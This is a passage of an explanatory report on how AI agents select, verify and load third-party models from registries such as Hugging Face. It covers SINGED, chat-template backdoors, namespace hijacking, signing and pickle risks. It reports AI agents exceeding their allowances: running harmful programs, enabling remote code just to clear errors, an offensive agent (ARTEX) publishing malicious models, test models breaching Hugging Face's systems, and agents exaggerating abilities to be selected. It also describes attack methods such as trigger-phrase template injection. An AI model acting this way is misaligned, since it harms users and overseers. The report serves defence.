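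For the firm with the French emails, most of the work may be labeling the test emails. If a classifier gets 80% of 50 test emails right, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 11 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish between most candidates. With 400 emails, it is about 4 points. A person has to supply the correct labels, because an agent that labels the emails itself only measures how often each model agrees with the agent.

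Requiring an agent to test candidates protects against bad answers but increases its exposure to malicious code. Unless someone else hosts the models, the agent has to download and load each one to test it, so testing ten models from unknown publishers means opening ten sets of unknown files. The agent therefore has to run the file checks before it loads any of them.

### When one of the candidates is harmful

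*SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when one option has a hidden side effect. The options were source-code programs, not models, though the fake Privacy Filter inspired the design. An agent receives an ordinary request, such as transcribing a recording or converting a table, and finds three programs with similar names and matching descriptions. All three return the correct result, but one also does something the task forbids, such as sending data elsewhere or reading an unrelated file. The agent can read all the code before installing anything, and the request doesn't mention security.

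In the first experiment, which covered four models and 180 trials, agents ran the harmful program in 27 of the 60 trials in which it was listed first and in none of the 120 in which it was listed second or third. The order was random and unrelated to safety. All 180 outputs were correct, so a user who checked only the outputs would not have noticed that a harmful program had run.

Across 20 models and five kinds of task, agents ran the harmful program in 162 of 500 trials when it came first, and in 5 of 1,000 otherwise. With the harmful program first, Mistral Large ran it in 23 of 25 trials and Kimi K2.5 in 22, while the newer Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol never ran it.

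The failures had a common pattern. In the first experiment, all 27 came from the 79 trials in which the agent inspected one program and stopped. None came from the 101 in which it looked at all three. Agents chose for themselves how much to read, so this alone doesn't prove that stopping early caused the failures. Xu and colleagues therefore varied the instructions on 323 matched cases:

| Instruction to the agent | Harmful program run, out of 323 |
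|---|---|
| Baseline | 132 (41%) |
| Inspect the program you chose | 82 (25%) |
| Judge what is necessary | 74 (23%) |
| Deliberate | 54 (17%) |
| Compare all candidates | 24 (7%) |

In the original first-place trials, "compare all" reduced the failures from 27 of 60 to none. In all 27 failures, the agent had opened the harmful program and had the telling code in view before running it. The code seems to have looked normal until the agent saw two programs that did the same job without it.

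The "compare all" instruction is easy to add and worth using, but it helps less outside the conditions where it worked best. Failures became more common under both "deliberate" and "compare all" when the harmful code was in a file that the main program imports. On two new kinds of task, "compare all" made almost no difference, with 25 failures in 60 trials against 26 in 60 for "deliberate". With programs built from real public packages, failures fell from 36 to 26 out of 162, a drop that could be due to chance.

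Comparing candidates also helps only when there is more than one. Seven models had never run the harmful program when they had three options. When it was the only option, they ran it in 55 of 175 trials, ranging from 3 of 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 14 of 25 for Kimi K3. Their earlier avoidance of it had therefore depended partly on having a good alternative. The firm could easily be in this position if only one model on the registry is described as sorting French messages by urgency.

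Two differences affect how these findings apply to models. First, an agent can compare the Python files in three model repositories much as it compared these programs, but it can't read three sets of weights and notice that one contains something extra. Second, registries usually order results by downloads or trending rank rather than at random. An attacker can inflate these measures to reach the first position, which proved so decisive here.

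### Judging a self-description

Agents also choose other agents. Evidence about how they do this is relevant to model cards because in both cases the agent starts from text that the candidate's publisher wrote. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol Google released in 2025, a service publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, skills and address. An orchestrating agent reads the card and decides whether to give the service a task.

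*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people labelled 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. The malicious card's marketing text included a request for the top recommendation. Manipulation is thus rare so far, though the population of cards is still tiny.

The researchers then asked nine language models to judge the cards. On the real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that were not benign and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 129 benign cards, too many for it to work as an automatic filter. On 600 altered copies of real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% and wrongly flagged 1 of the 60 originals. On 260 invented manipulative cards, the share caught ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5.

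Inflated claims meant to sway a ranking were among the harder kinds of manipulation for many judges to catch. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 57% of them in the invented set, and two smaller open models caught 17%. This is discouraging for model cards, where phrases like "state of the art" are common and manipulation is even harder to tell from enthusiasm.

These detection rates come from models that had been told to look for manipulation. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not measure how often an orchestrating agent would have admitted the same services. An agent looking for a classifier has no such warning, so it may well notice less. Having a separate model with no tools or memory read the card first is a sensible precaution, provided someone has measured how often it raises false alarms.

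### Evidence in place of prose

Free text is easy to abuse, so registries could ask publishers for information that a program can check. Pautsch and colleagues propose this for a registry of agents, and much of the design would suit models. Each entry has a manifest, a structured file that lists the agent's functions, inputs, required permissions and dependencies. The registry rejects a manifest with missing or malformed fields and stores each version under a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so any later change is visible.

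Performance claims go into separate evidence records. Each record covers one exact version and includes the test method, settings and outputs so that others can repeat the test. Search ranks results by relevance and evidence instead of popularity, and excludes versions that the publisher or registry has revoked.

If evaluation scores were tied to the exact model files tested, a quantised copy could not inherit scores measured on the original weights, and a publisher who replaced the files would lose the old scores. Hugging Face's verified badges and leaderboard interface already provide part of this.

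Publishers may game this evidence too. In the AgentHub trial, some agents misrepresented their abilities to be selected, and the researchers plan tests with agents built to exaggerate. A format check only establishes that a field is filled in, so a false entry can pass. Reproducing a score does not rule out that the model trained on the test questions. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues similarly note that a signature proves who published a card but not whether its claims are honest.

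The objection is right, but the proposal still helps. Faking a reproducible result is harder than writing a false sentence in a model card, because the model has to actually score well on the test. The proposal helps most when someone other than the publisher runs the test, on questions the publisher hasn't seen. Even then, the results are much better evidence of a model's ability than of its hidden behaviour.

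### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to measure how often agents load an unsafe model from a live registry. SINGED is the closest substitute, because its agents searched for, inspected, chose and ran third-party files, and the researchers recorded what those files did. But its overall failure rate of 11% is weak evidence of the rate on Hugging Face. One in three candidates was harmful by design, and the share among models an agent would find on Hugging Face is unknown. The three candidates also had matching metadata, so the agents couldn't be misled by a false download count or reassured by a familiar namespace. Because the programs were source code, the experiment did not test for harm in model weights.

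## Confirming the publisher and fixing the version

After choosing a model, an agent requests its files by address. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, from_pretrained("Author/ModelName") downloads the newest files under that name, so whoever controls the "Author" account at the time determines what the agent gets. If the call also specifies a revision, it downloads that saved version of the repository, or fails if the version isn't there.

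To fix a version, the caller has to give its commit hash. Git, the version-control system that Hugging Face's repositories use, computes this 40-character code from the files and their history. The library also accepts a branch name such as "main" or a tag such as "v1.0", but a publisher can move either one to different files.

Many projects don't fix a version. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, ran a code analyser over 200 open-source programs that use language models, and it flagged 72 for calling a model without a fixed version. The count includes calls to commercial services, where "gpt-4o" can refer to different versions over time and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to only one, so the rate for registry downloads alone is unknown. The researchers didn't estimate how many cases their tool missed.

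### When an account name changes hands

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner can then create a repository with the old model's name, and every program that still requests the old address gets the new owner's files.

Users may get some warning if the first owner deleted the account. The address returns a "not found" error until someone else takes it, so programs break and their developers may investigate.

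According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* guide, an administrator can move a repository from one organisation to another, which a company might do after buying a smaller one. Requests for the old address then redirect to the new one, so users have no reason to update their code. If the company later deletes the old organisation, a stranger can register its name and create a repository at the old address, which replaces the redirect. Programs that still use that address then load the stranger's files without interruption or warning.

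Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models directly from Hugging Face and puts a green check mark beside those that Google has verified as deployable. Several models with a check mark came from publishers who had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded their own model under the original model's name. It contained code that would give them remote access. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the dedicated container running it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

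The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint that served the model. This gave them initial access to the user's Azure environment. They later removed the code from both models. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also listed several models with names that anyone could register, but the researchers don't describe a test there.

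Saraf and Balassiano then searched GitHub for code that downloads Hugging Face models and checked whether the publishers' accounts still existed. Thousands of projects, some of them well known, used at least one name that a stranger could register. They give no exact count and don't report any real attack that used the method. They also found names open to registration in model cards, documentation and example notebooks, where a coding agent looks for working code to copy. An agent may also recall an abandoned name from its training.

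### Whether the gap has closed

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This protects customers who deploy through Vertex AI, but not programs that download directly from Hugging Face.

Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describe no change by either and conclude that the risk "still exists". SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* also mentions no change other than Google's scans. Hugging Face doesn't seem to have announced a general fix since then.

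Hugging Face had known about the weakness since 2023, when the security firm Legit Security reported it for renamed accounts. According to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, Hugging Face replied that it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models, which left staff to retire the rest by hand. This automatic process had missed at least one large account. Legit Security's *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted by the Hugging Face AIJacking attack* describes how the firm took over "sberbank-ai", the former name of an account whose models had a combined 250,000-plus downloads. Hugging Face blocked that name after the report.

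GitHub's *Username reference* provides an example of a published rule for retiring names. When a user renames an account, GitHub permanently retires the full names of the account's public container images (packaged programs) that have more than 5,000 downloads. But any rule based on popularity leaves out models with few downloads. A French urgency classifier with a few dozen downloads would probably not qualify, even if it were the only model of its kind and several firms depended on it.

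Hosted applications have had related problems. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) found that two users' Hugging Face Spaces could end up with the same web address, and that a Space's access tokens stayed valid after it changed owners. They reported both flaws to the company. These flaws matter when an agent tries a model through somebody's Space to avoid downloading it.

### Accounts that imitate organisations

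A publisher can also mislead users by creating an account that looks official. *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, a 2024 report by the security firm Protect AI, lists Hugging Face accounts that impersonated Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. Several of these accounts hosted models with malicious code.

One repository, alshaya/mobilenet, appeared to come from the retail company Alshaya Group. When a user loaded the model, it sent the machine's environment variables to an outside server. Environment variables are settings that programs read from their session, and they often include access keys, such as an agent's tokens.

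Another account, facebook-llama, imitated Meta's official account, meta-llama. When a user loaded its model and allowed custom code to run, the code contacted an outside website. The account name contains no misspelling, so a check for near-identical spelling could easily miss it. Open-OSS, the account that published the fake Privacy Filter, had a name that resembled OpenAI's even less.

Hugging Face gives verified organisations a badge. Protect AI points out that people easily overlook a missing badge on the website, and that software downloading a model gets no sign of whether the account has one. An agent therefore needs an instruction to check the organisation's page for the badge as a separate step.

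### The checks, in order

The cheapest checks come first, and an agent can do the first three before it downloads anything.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the link from the publisher's own website | The publisher itself points to this repository | Whether the model is safe. Many individual publishers have no website |
| Look for the verified badge | Hugging Face has confirmed the organisation | An honest publisher may have no badge |
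| Compare the age of the account and repository with the model's release date | A mismatch suggests an imitation or a re-registered name | A thief may control an old account |
| Record the commit hash and request that revision | Later downloads return the same version or fail | Whether that version was ever sound |
| Hash the downloaded files and compare them with a trusted record | The files on this machine match the record | Who made them, if the record came from the same place as the files |
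| Verify the signature against the signer's expected identity | Somebody with control of that identity signed exactly these files | Whether the signer is honest, and whether someone stole the login |

Starting from the publisher's website matters more for agents than for people. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that language models often invent the account name in a code repository's address, and that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Asking a second model to confirm an address is therefore weak protection. An agent should copy the address from a page the publisher controls, and it should find that page without using a link in the model card it is checking.

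The age check is particularly useful against name reuse. If the model came out in 2022 and the repository was created last month, the agent should stop and ask. The creation date is already in the search record, so the comparison takes almost no extra work. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because a publisher may have deleted and rebuilt its own repository.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning existing code for model names, including those in default settings and comments. Legit Security recommends replacing any address that redirects with the address it leads to. An agent could do both in one pass through a project by requesting each address, noting errors and redirects, and proposing corrections for someone to review.

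These checks work best for models from well-known organisations. If the firm with the French emails chooses a classifier published by an individual, there may be no website, badge or announced release date to check. The agent can still fix the version, but it can't establish much about the publisher's identity.

### What pinning does

Pinning, which means requesting one fixed revision of a model, stops the model from changing unnoticed. It protects against name reuse because a stranger's new repository under the old name doesn't contain the pinned commit, so the download fails. It also helps when a publisher uploads harmless files and alters them days later. Hugging Face recommended pinning after the 2023 report, according to Legit Security.

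The hash has to be in the script that loads the model. A note in the agent's summary isn't enough, because an agent can inspect one address and load another, as ML Intern did in KDnuggets' test. An adapter needs two hashes, one for the adapter and one for the base model named in its settings.

*ASCENT* (2026), a paper on helping language models handle long texts, is a good example of careful practice. Its experiments load every model from a recorded Hugging Face revision. For most models, the settings also record the size and SHA-256 hash of each weight file. Before loading, the program recomputes the hashes and stops if one doesn't match. The four weight files of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models, total 15.2 gigabytes and take about 15 seconds to hash at one gigabyte per second.

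The pin determines only which version the program requests. Checking the file hashes confirms that the files now on the disk are the recorded ones, and can reveal a damaged download or a file that another program on the machine has since overwritten.

If the agent copies the expected hash from the page that supplied the model, the comparison can only detect transfer errors or later changes. A hash from the publisher's own website, or from a copy that a colleague checked last year, is independent evidence.

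The difference would matter most if someone compromised the registry. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. But an intruder who could replace a model could probably also replace the hashes shown beside it, and then only a record kept elsewhere would reveal the change.

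### What pinning misses

A pin keeps whichever version the user chose, whether or not it is safe. Nesbitt (2026) writes in *Signing is for the bad days* that a recorded hash for a software package shows that the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded it, but not "whether they were ever the right bytes". An agent that looks up the newest commit and writes it into the script has fixed the version without checking it. If that version is malicious, the pin makes every later run load the same malicious files.

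Pinning also blocks repairs. Weights rarely need security updates, but a repository's custom code or chat template can have a flaw, and the fix comes in a new revision. A program pinned to the flawed revision will keep loading it until someone changes the hash. The publisher may also withdraw a model after discovering a problem, and a firm that runs a local copy might never find out.

Teams usually check for new revisions on a schedule and treat each one as a new model. For the firm with the French emails, this means repeating the file checks and rerunning the labelled test emails before changing the pinned hash. An agent can prepare this and show what differs between the two revisions. Letting it update the pin by itself whenever a newer version appears would remove most of the protection that pinning provides.

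For sensitive or production systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and verifying the repository, then copying it to storage the organisation controls. The copy keeps working if the publisher deletes the original. Later changes on Hugging Face don't affect the copy, so someone still has to check the original for corrections.

### How model signing works

Hashes identify files but not people. A digital signature connects the two. In April 2025 Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a signing library for models, which it had built with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Two months later Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out a standard format for the signatures. The process has four steps:

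1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file that belongs to the model, such as the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a single list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, which only the publisher should have, and saves the signature in a separate file.
4. The user's software computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

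The signature covers the whole manifest, so it also protects the small files. If someone edited the tokenizer but left the weights alone, the check would fail.

The user still needs to know whose key it is. The standard allows several options, including a certificate from a company's own system, a certificate the publisher issued to itself, and a bare key with no certificate. In the last two cases, nobody else vouches for the signer, so the user has to get the key from the publisher by some other trusted route.

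Sigstore, an open-source signing system, lets signers use an ordinary login instead of a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as an email address or an automated build process on GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity and expires after about ten minutes. The signer uses the key to sign the model, then discards the key.

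The signature and certificate go into a public log that anyone can search. The publisher uploads the model with the certificate and proof of the log entry. A user can verify the model years later, because the log shows that it was signed while the certificate was valid. A company can also watch the log for signatures made in its name that it doesn't recognise.

Users of this system rely on the login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and the checking software. *No, not RSA-2048*, a December 3, 2026 report from the security firm Chainguard, describes a flaw in how these parts worked together. An attacker with one stolen login token could have kept producing valid signatures indefinitely, despite the ten-minute limit. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw on November 22, the day Chainguard reported it, but users who haven't updated the checking software may still be exposed.

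### What a valid signature is worth

Sigstore's verification command requires the user to enter the identity they expect, so the result is only as reliable as the source of that identity. If the agent gets the identity from Qwen's own website and the check passes, someone with control of Qwen's signing identity signed these exact files. But a malicious publisher can put their own identity in the model card, and if the agent copies it from there, the check will pass on files that publisher signed.

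Anyone with an email address can get a Sigstore certificate, including someone who created the address to publish malware. A valid signature from an unknown publisher therefore shows little more than that the files haven't changed since that person signed them. But a signature can still show that the same identity released a new version, which is useful if the firm has used a stranger's classifier for a year without trouble.

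A known publisher's signature also has limits. An honest company can sign a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned. Someone who steals a publisher's login can sign in the publisher's name. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that when a package registry signs uploads itself, a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a real one.

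For now, an agent on Hugging Face will often have no signature to check. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the groups behind the standard have built it into NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle. HiddenLayer describes the two sites more cautiously as "actively adopting" it. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face, so an agent can't treat a missing signature as suspicious, and rejecting every unsigned model might leave it with no options.

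### Signatures and quantised copies

Even when a publisher signs a model, the signature doesn't cover the quantised copies that many people run, because their files are different. The maker of a copy can sign it too, but Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who tampered with the model while converting it could also produce a valid signature.

To confirm that a copy is faithful, a third party has to repeat the conversion and get an identical file. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has reached this standard for over 96% of its packages. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable model files. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion.

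This result is less serious than it sounds. In every case, the missing item was the build environment, such as the compiler and the type of processor, which affects how numbers are rounded and therefore the exact bytes in the file. The GGUF format has no field for these details, so even a careful publisher would have had to record them elsewhere, such as in the model card. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight quantised files from four repositories. From the model cards alone, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on a standard PC processor.

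The gap looks fixable because one compiler setting produced identical files on all the systems tested, with almost no loss of quality. However, that setting isn't the default in llama.cpp, the main software for making these files.

Until publishers record these details, an agent that wants a small Qwen model has three options. It can look for one of the few conversions that Qwen publishes itself. It can download the original weights, verify them and quantise them on the firm's own machine, which takes more disk space and time but removes the third party. Or it can accept a community copy and trust whoever converted it as well as Qwen.

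Repeating the conversion can't help if the original weights are malicious. Liu and Tsai exclude this case from their method because a faithful conversion of a malicious model produces a file that passes the comparison.

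## Inspecting the files before anything is loaded

Files that match their recorded hash or signature may still be unsafe to open. Depending on the file format and settings, opening a model can run instructions stored in the weight file, import Python files from the repository, or add hidden text to every prompt. An agent can check for all of these after downloading the files and before opening them, because the relevant parts are either readable text or have a fixed layout.

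### Pickle files

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. Some of these instructions call a function by name, which is useful for objects that need special construction. But the format allows almost any function, so a pickle can start a program, read files or contact a server while it loads. PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running neural networks, uses pickle for its traditional weight files. Joblib, a Python library often used to save small classifiers, also uses pickle. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) point out in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* that joblib's documentation warns against loading files from untrusted sources.

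Safetensors is the safer format because it holds no instructions to run. Düzgün notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) that the loader also rejects a file if its declared tensors (arrays of weights) don't fill it exactly. This prevents anyone from attaching extra data to the end.

A repository may hold the same weights in both pickle and safetensors formats, so the agent should also set the library to load only safetensors. If only a pickle file exists, PyTorch 2.6 and later offer some protection because, by default, they let a pickle rebuild weights and little else. A caller can turn this restriction off, and it doesn't apply to files loaded with joblib.

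Safetensors protects only the weight file. The same repository can still contain harmful code or a harmful chat template, and the weights themselves can contain a backdoor.

### Custom code

The Python files that come with some unusual models run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts. Transformers imports them only if the caller enables the trust_remote_code setting.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted repositories with custom code on five registries. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories had it, or 1.74%. The shares were 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, while all 42 repositories on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab had custom code. The count includes any repository with the registry's custom-code tag or certain file names, so some of these models may load without custom code.

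Refusing custom code is safer and, judging by these figures, gives up little. More than 98% of Hugging Face repositories remain available, and 64% of those with custom code are for text generation, which the firm with the French emails doesn't need. Anyone who wants the newest designs gives up more. New custom-code repositories peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, the month when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3.

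An agent may turn the setting on without considering the risk. When a model needs custom code and the caller hasn't allowed it, Transformers stops with an error message that names the setting to change. An agent that only tries to get past errors will change it and continue. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 developer discussions and found that people misunderstand the setting too. Many users thought it only allowed the library to load metadata, and others confused it with pinning a revision.

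If no other model is suitable, somebody has to read the code at the pinned revision, including every file the library would import and the files those files import. Siddiq and colleagues traced these imports and found that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files in their collection could run during loading. Tracing the imports therefore saves about half the reading. It also matters for safety, because the agents in the SINGED experiments missed harmful code more often when it was in an imported file.

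A user who reads a repository's pinned code can still miss code that arrives later, because the pinned code may download the newest version of something else. Bandit, a program that checks Python code for security problems, reported 3,803 places where custom code on Hugging Face downloads from the site without fixing a revision, which Bandit classes as unsafe.

### What code analysers found

Siddiq and colleagues ran four analysers on the code that could run during loading. For Hugging Face, the results were:

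| Analyser | Repositories flagged, out of 36,697 | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | A type of debugging check, 78% of findings |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | NumPy or pickle use within PyTorch code, 76% |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | A possible timing leak when comparing secrets, 98% |
| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | The signature of a 3D graphics file format, 83% |

Most of these findings have little to do with malware. For example, a debugging check can make a program fragile, but it doesn't steal data. The researchers take the timing warnings as evidence of poor security habits, which may be too harsh. Code for language models constantly compares tokens, and "token" is also a word for a login key, so the analyser may flag these comparisons by mistake. The researchers say that matches from YARA, which searches for traces of known malware, mostly identify file types, not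 attacks.

Which registry looks worst also depends on the analyser. Bandit flagged 31.9% of the repositories on OpenCSG and 6.7% on ModelScope, while Semgrep flagged 4.5% and 15.9% respectively. The reported share of repositories with security problems therefore depends heavily on the tool.

### Configuration that points to code

An entry in a model's configuration can make the library take part of the model's definition from a Python file in the repository. An agent can find such an entry by reading the configuration as text. The entry means that loading the model involves custom code, but it isn't evidence of an attack, because honest publishers of unusual models use it too.

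Refusing custom code makes such an entry ineffective if the loading software works as intended, but sometimes it doesn't. In June 2026, Underhill's *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* reported a Hugging Face flaw that let malicious models run code. This protection therefore also depends on keeping the loading library up to date.

The fake Llama model that JFrog found on November 24, 2026 used this route along with two others. ThreatRoundup reports that its configuration pointed to Python files that stole credentials, that two pickle files held the same code, and that its chat template was written to break out of the program that renders templates. Current default settings block all three. Transformers doesn't run custom code without permission and renders templates in a restricted environment, and PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickles. But some inference servers render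 templates without that restriction and would have been exposed to the template attack.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent, ARTEX, is an offensive hacking tool and was running GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face.

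Five hours later, the same account, now renamed, published a second fake model, this time without weights. A pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. A dry run would have revealed the missing weights.

Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victim apart from the agent. Only two of the 13 were fake models. Nine were malformed repositories that the agent used to probe a tokenizer loader, and the names of the other two suggest they were there to receive stolen data.

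### Chat templates

Most chat templates, the programs that format a conversation for the model, are written in Jinja2. This small programming language has conditions and loops, which let one template handle ordinary chat, tool calls and visible reasoning. In formats other than GGUF, the template is usually in a separate file.

A template can cause harm in two ways. It can attack the program that renders it, as the template in the fake Llama model was written to do. Restricting what templates can do prevents most such attacks. A template can also use ordinary features to add instructions to the prompt. This runs no foreign code on the machine, so the restriction doesn't help. The model receives the added text as though it came from whoever set up the system, and the user never sees it in the chat window.

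Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested this on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They changed only the templates. Each altered template added a hidden instruction when the user's message contained a chosen phrase, and otherwise produced the same text as the original. They asked each model 500 factual questions with both the original and the altered template, each with and without the phrase.

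Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template and the phrase were both present. With only one of them, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him. In another test, altered templates made models include a web address the researchers had chosen in 90% of replies, and models never included it otherwise. The attack worked about equally well in all four inference programs the researchers tried. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack through the template stored with a model's tokenizer.

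Agents were vulnerable too. On AgentDojo, a test of whether agents resist planted instructions, three models carried out the hidden instruction in 61%, 69% and 19% of triggered cases. Fogel and colleagues read the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, which had the lowest rate, and found that it mostly ran out of space or concentrated on the user's task rather than refusing, so the lower rate doesn't show that it was safer. In a small demonstration, a shopping agent sent the user's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials and completed the purchase normally each time.

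Defences against prompt injection (planted instructions in text that an agent reads) did little, because they check user messages, web pages and tool results for instructions, and a template adds its text above all of these. One defence reduced Mistral-8B's failure rate on a second benchmark from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

A brief trial is unlikely to reveal such a template. If the firm with the French emails ran 400 test emails through a poisoned chat model, the results would look normal unless one of the emails contained the phrase. An ordinary text classifier doesn't use a chat template, which is one reason for the firm to prefer it.

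### Comparing a template with the original

It is safer to compare the template with the one in the base model's official repository. Both are plain text, so a program can show every difference without loading the model, and an added block of instructions will usually stand out. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this comparison.

Many differences between a copy's template and the official one will be harmless, because organisations often change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own instructions or safety rules. The official template may also have changed since somebody made the copy. To make the comparison, the agent needs to know the true base model, which many publishers don't declare. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the template is safe if the original publisher is malicious.

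Another option is to ignore the template in the file and supply a reviewed one. This avoids any instructions hidden in the file's template, but a replacement that doesn't suit the model can lower its performance or stop it working.

A registry could do much of this work once for everybody. In April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them. A small team could review that many and then look only at new ones. The researchers told Hugging Face and the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, about their findings before publication, but neither committed to a fix. Automatic searches for suspicious patterns would also help, although Fogel and colleagues say a careful attacker could evade them.

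### The Malspark scan

Until November 2026 the published evidence on poisoned templates came mainly from laboratory tests. On November 26 Düzgün, who runs the Malspark security project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. They came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The scan read 572,184 templates and searched for hidden data without running any of the models, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

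| | Mir2k account | timdedid account |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models | 2 | 3, all identical |
| Downloads by November 27 | 1,946 | 482 |
| Intended victims | People running models on Windows | Coding agents that can run commands |
| What the template does | Makes the model begin each reply with a command for the user to run | Adds a false system instruction to download and run a script when a message contains a very common phrase |

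The two Mir2k files also contained a Windows program that steals passwords and gives an outsider control of the computer. It was stored after the last tensor in each file, in a part that model-loading software never reads. It could only start if somebody ran the command that the model printed, which extracted and launched it.

An agent could make the same mistake as a person. If it uses the model as a tool and reads the replies, it sees the command at the top of each one and may treat that command as a step in the task.

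Mir2k uploaded its two models on November 22 and 24 with clean templates, then changed the templates twice on November 26. An agent that checked only the templates on November 25 would have passed both models. Pinning that revision would have kept the clean template, but the file would still have contained the hidden program. Comparing the file's length with the position where its last tensor ends would have revealed the extra data as early as the day of upload.

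The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's title is the number of downloads, not people. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 got a template that didn't yet print the command. The number of people who ran the hidden program is unknown.

Hugging Face has since disabled all five repositories. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that downloads had reached 2,807 by November 28, and that a copy of one timdedid model was still available that day from Ollama, another source of local models. An agent that checks only whether Hugging Face has removed a model could therefore still find it elsewhere.

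According to Faisal, the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so Düzgün found about one malicious model per 45,000. The true rate is probably higher, because the scan could detect only the patterns it checked for, in models that were still public that day. The result is weak evidence about pickle files or custom code.

### Flagged models in use

Nguyen and colleagues studied whether developers use models that a scanner has already flagged. In January 2026 they took 16,977 Hugging Face models from a database kept by Protect AI, one of the companies that scan the site. They then searched public code on GitHub for the models' exact names.

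They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 code repositories. The flagged models also served as the base for 419 other models and appeared in 1,239 Spaces.

A reference in code doesn't prove that anyone loaded the model, and some references are harmless. The flagged model with the most references, 976 across 350 repositories, is one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests.

To see how developers used the models, the researchers analysed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They traced each model's name through the code and looked for recurring patterns. None of these patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. When the code checked something before loading a model, it was usually a practical matter, such as whether a copy was already on the disk. The analysis would have missed a check that only one project used or one in a company's download system.

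The researchers then examined 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the reported problem, and judged 553 of them unsafe. According to the study, the loading function offered no safeguard against pickle code in 272 cases, and in another 261 the developer had either turned a safeguard off or left it unspecified. Recent versions of PyTorch apply the safeguard by default, so leaving it unspecified can be safe, and the number of programs exposed today may be lower. The study also found 48 cases in which the code explicitly allowed custom code.

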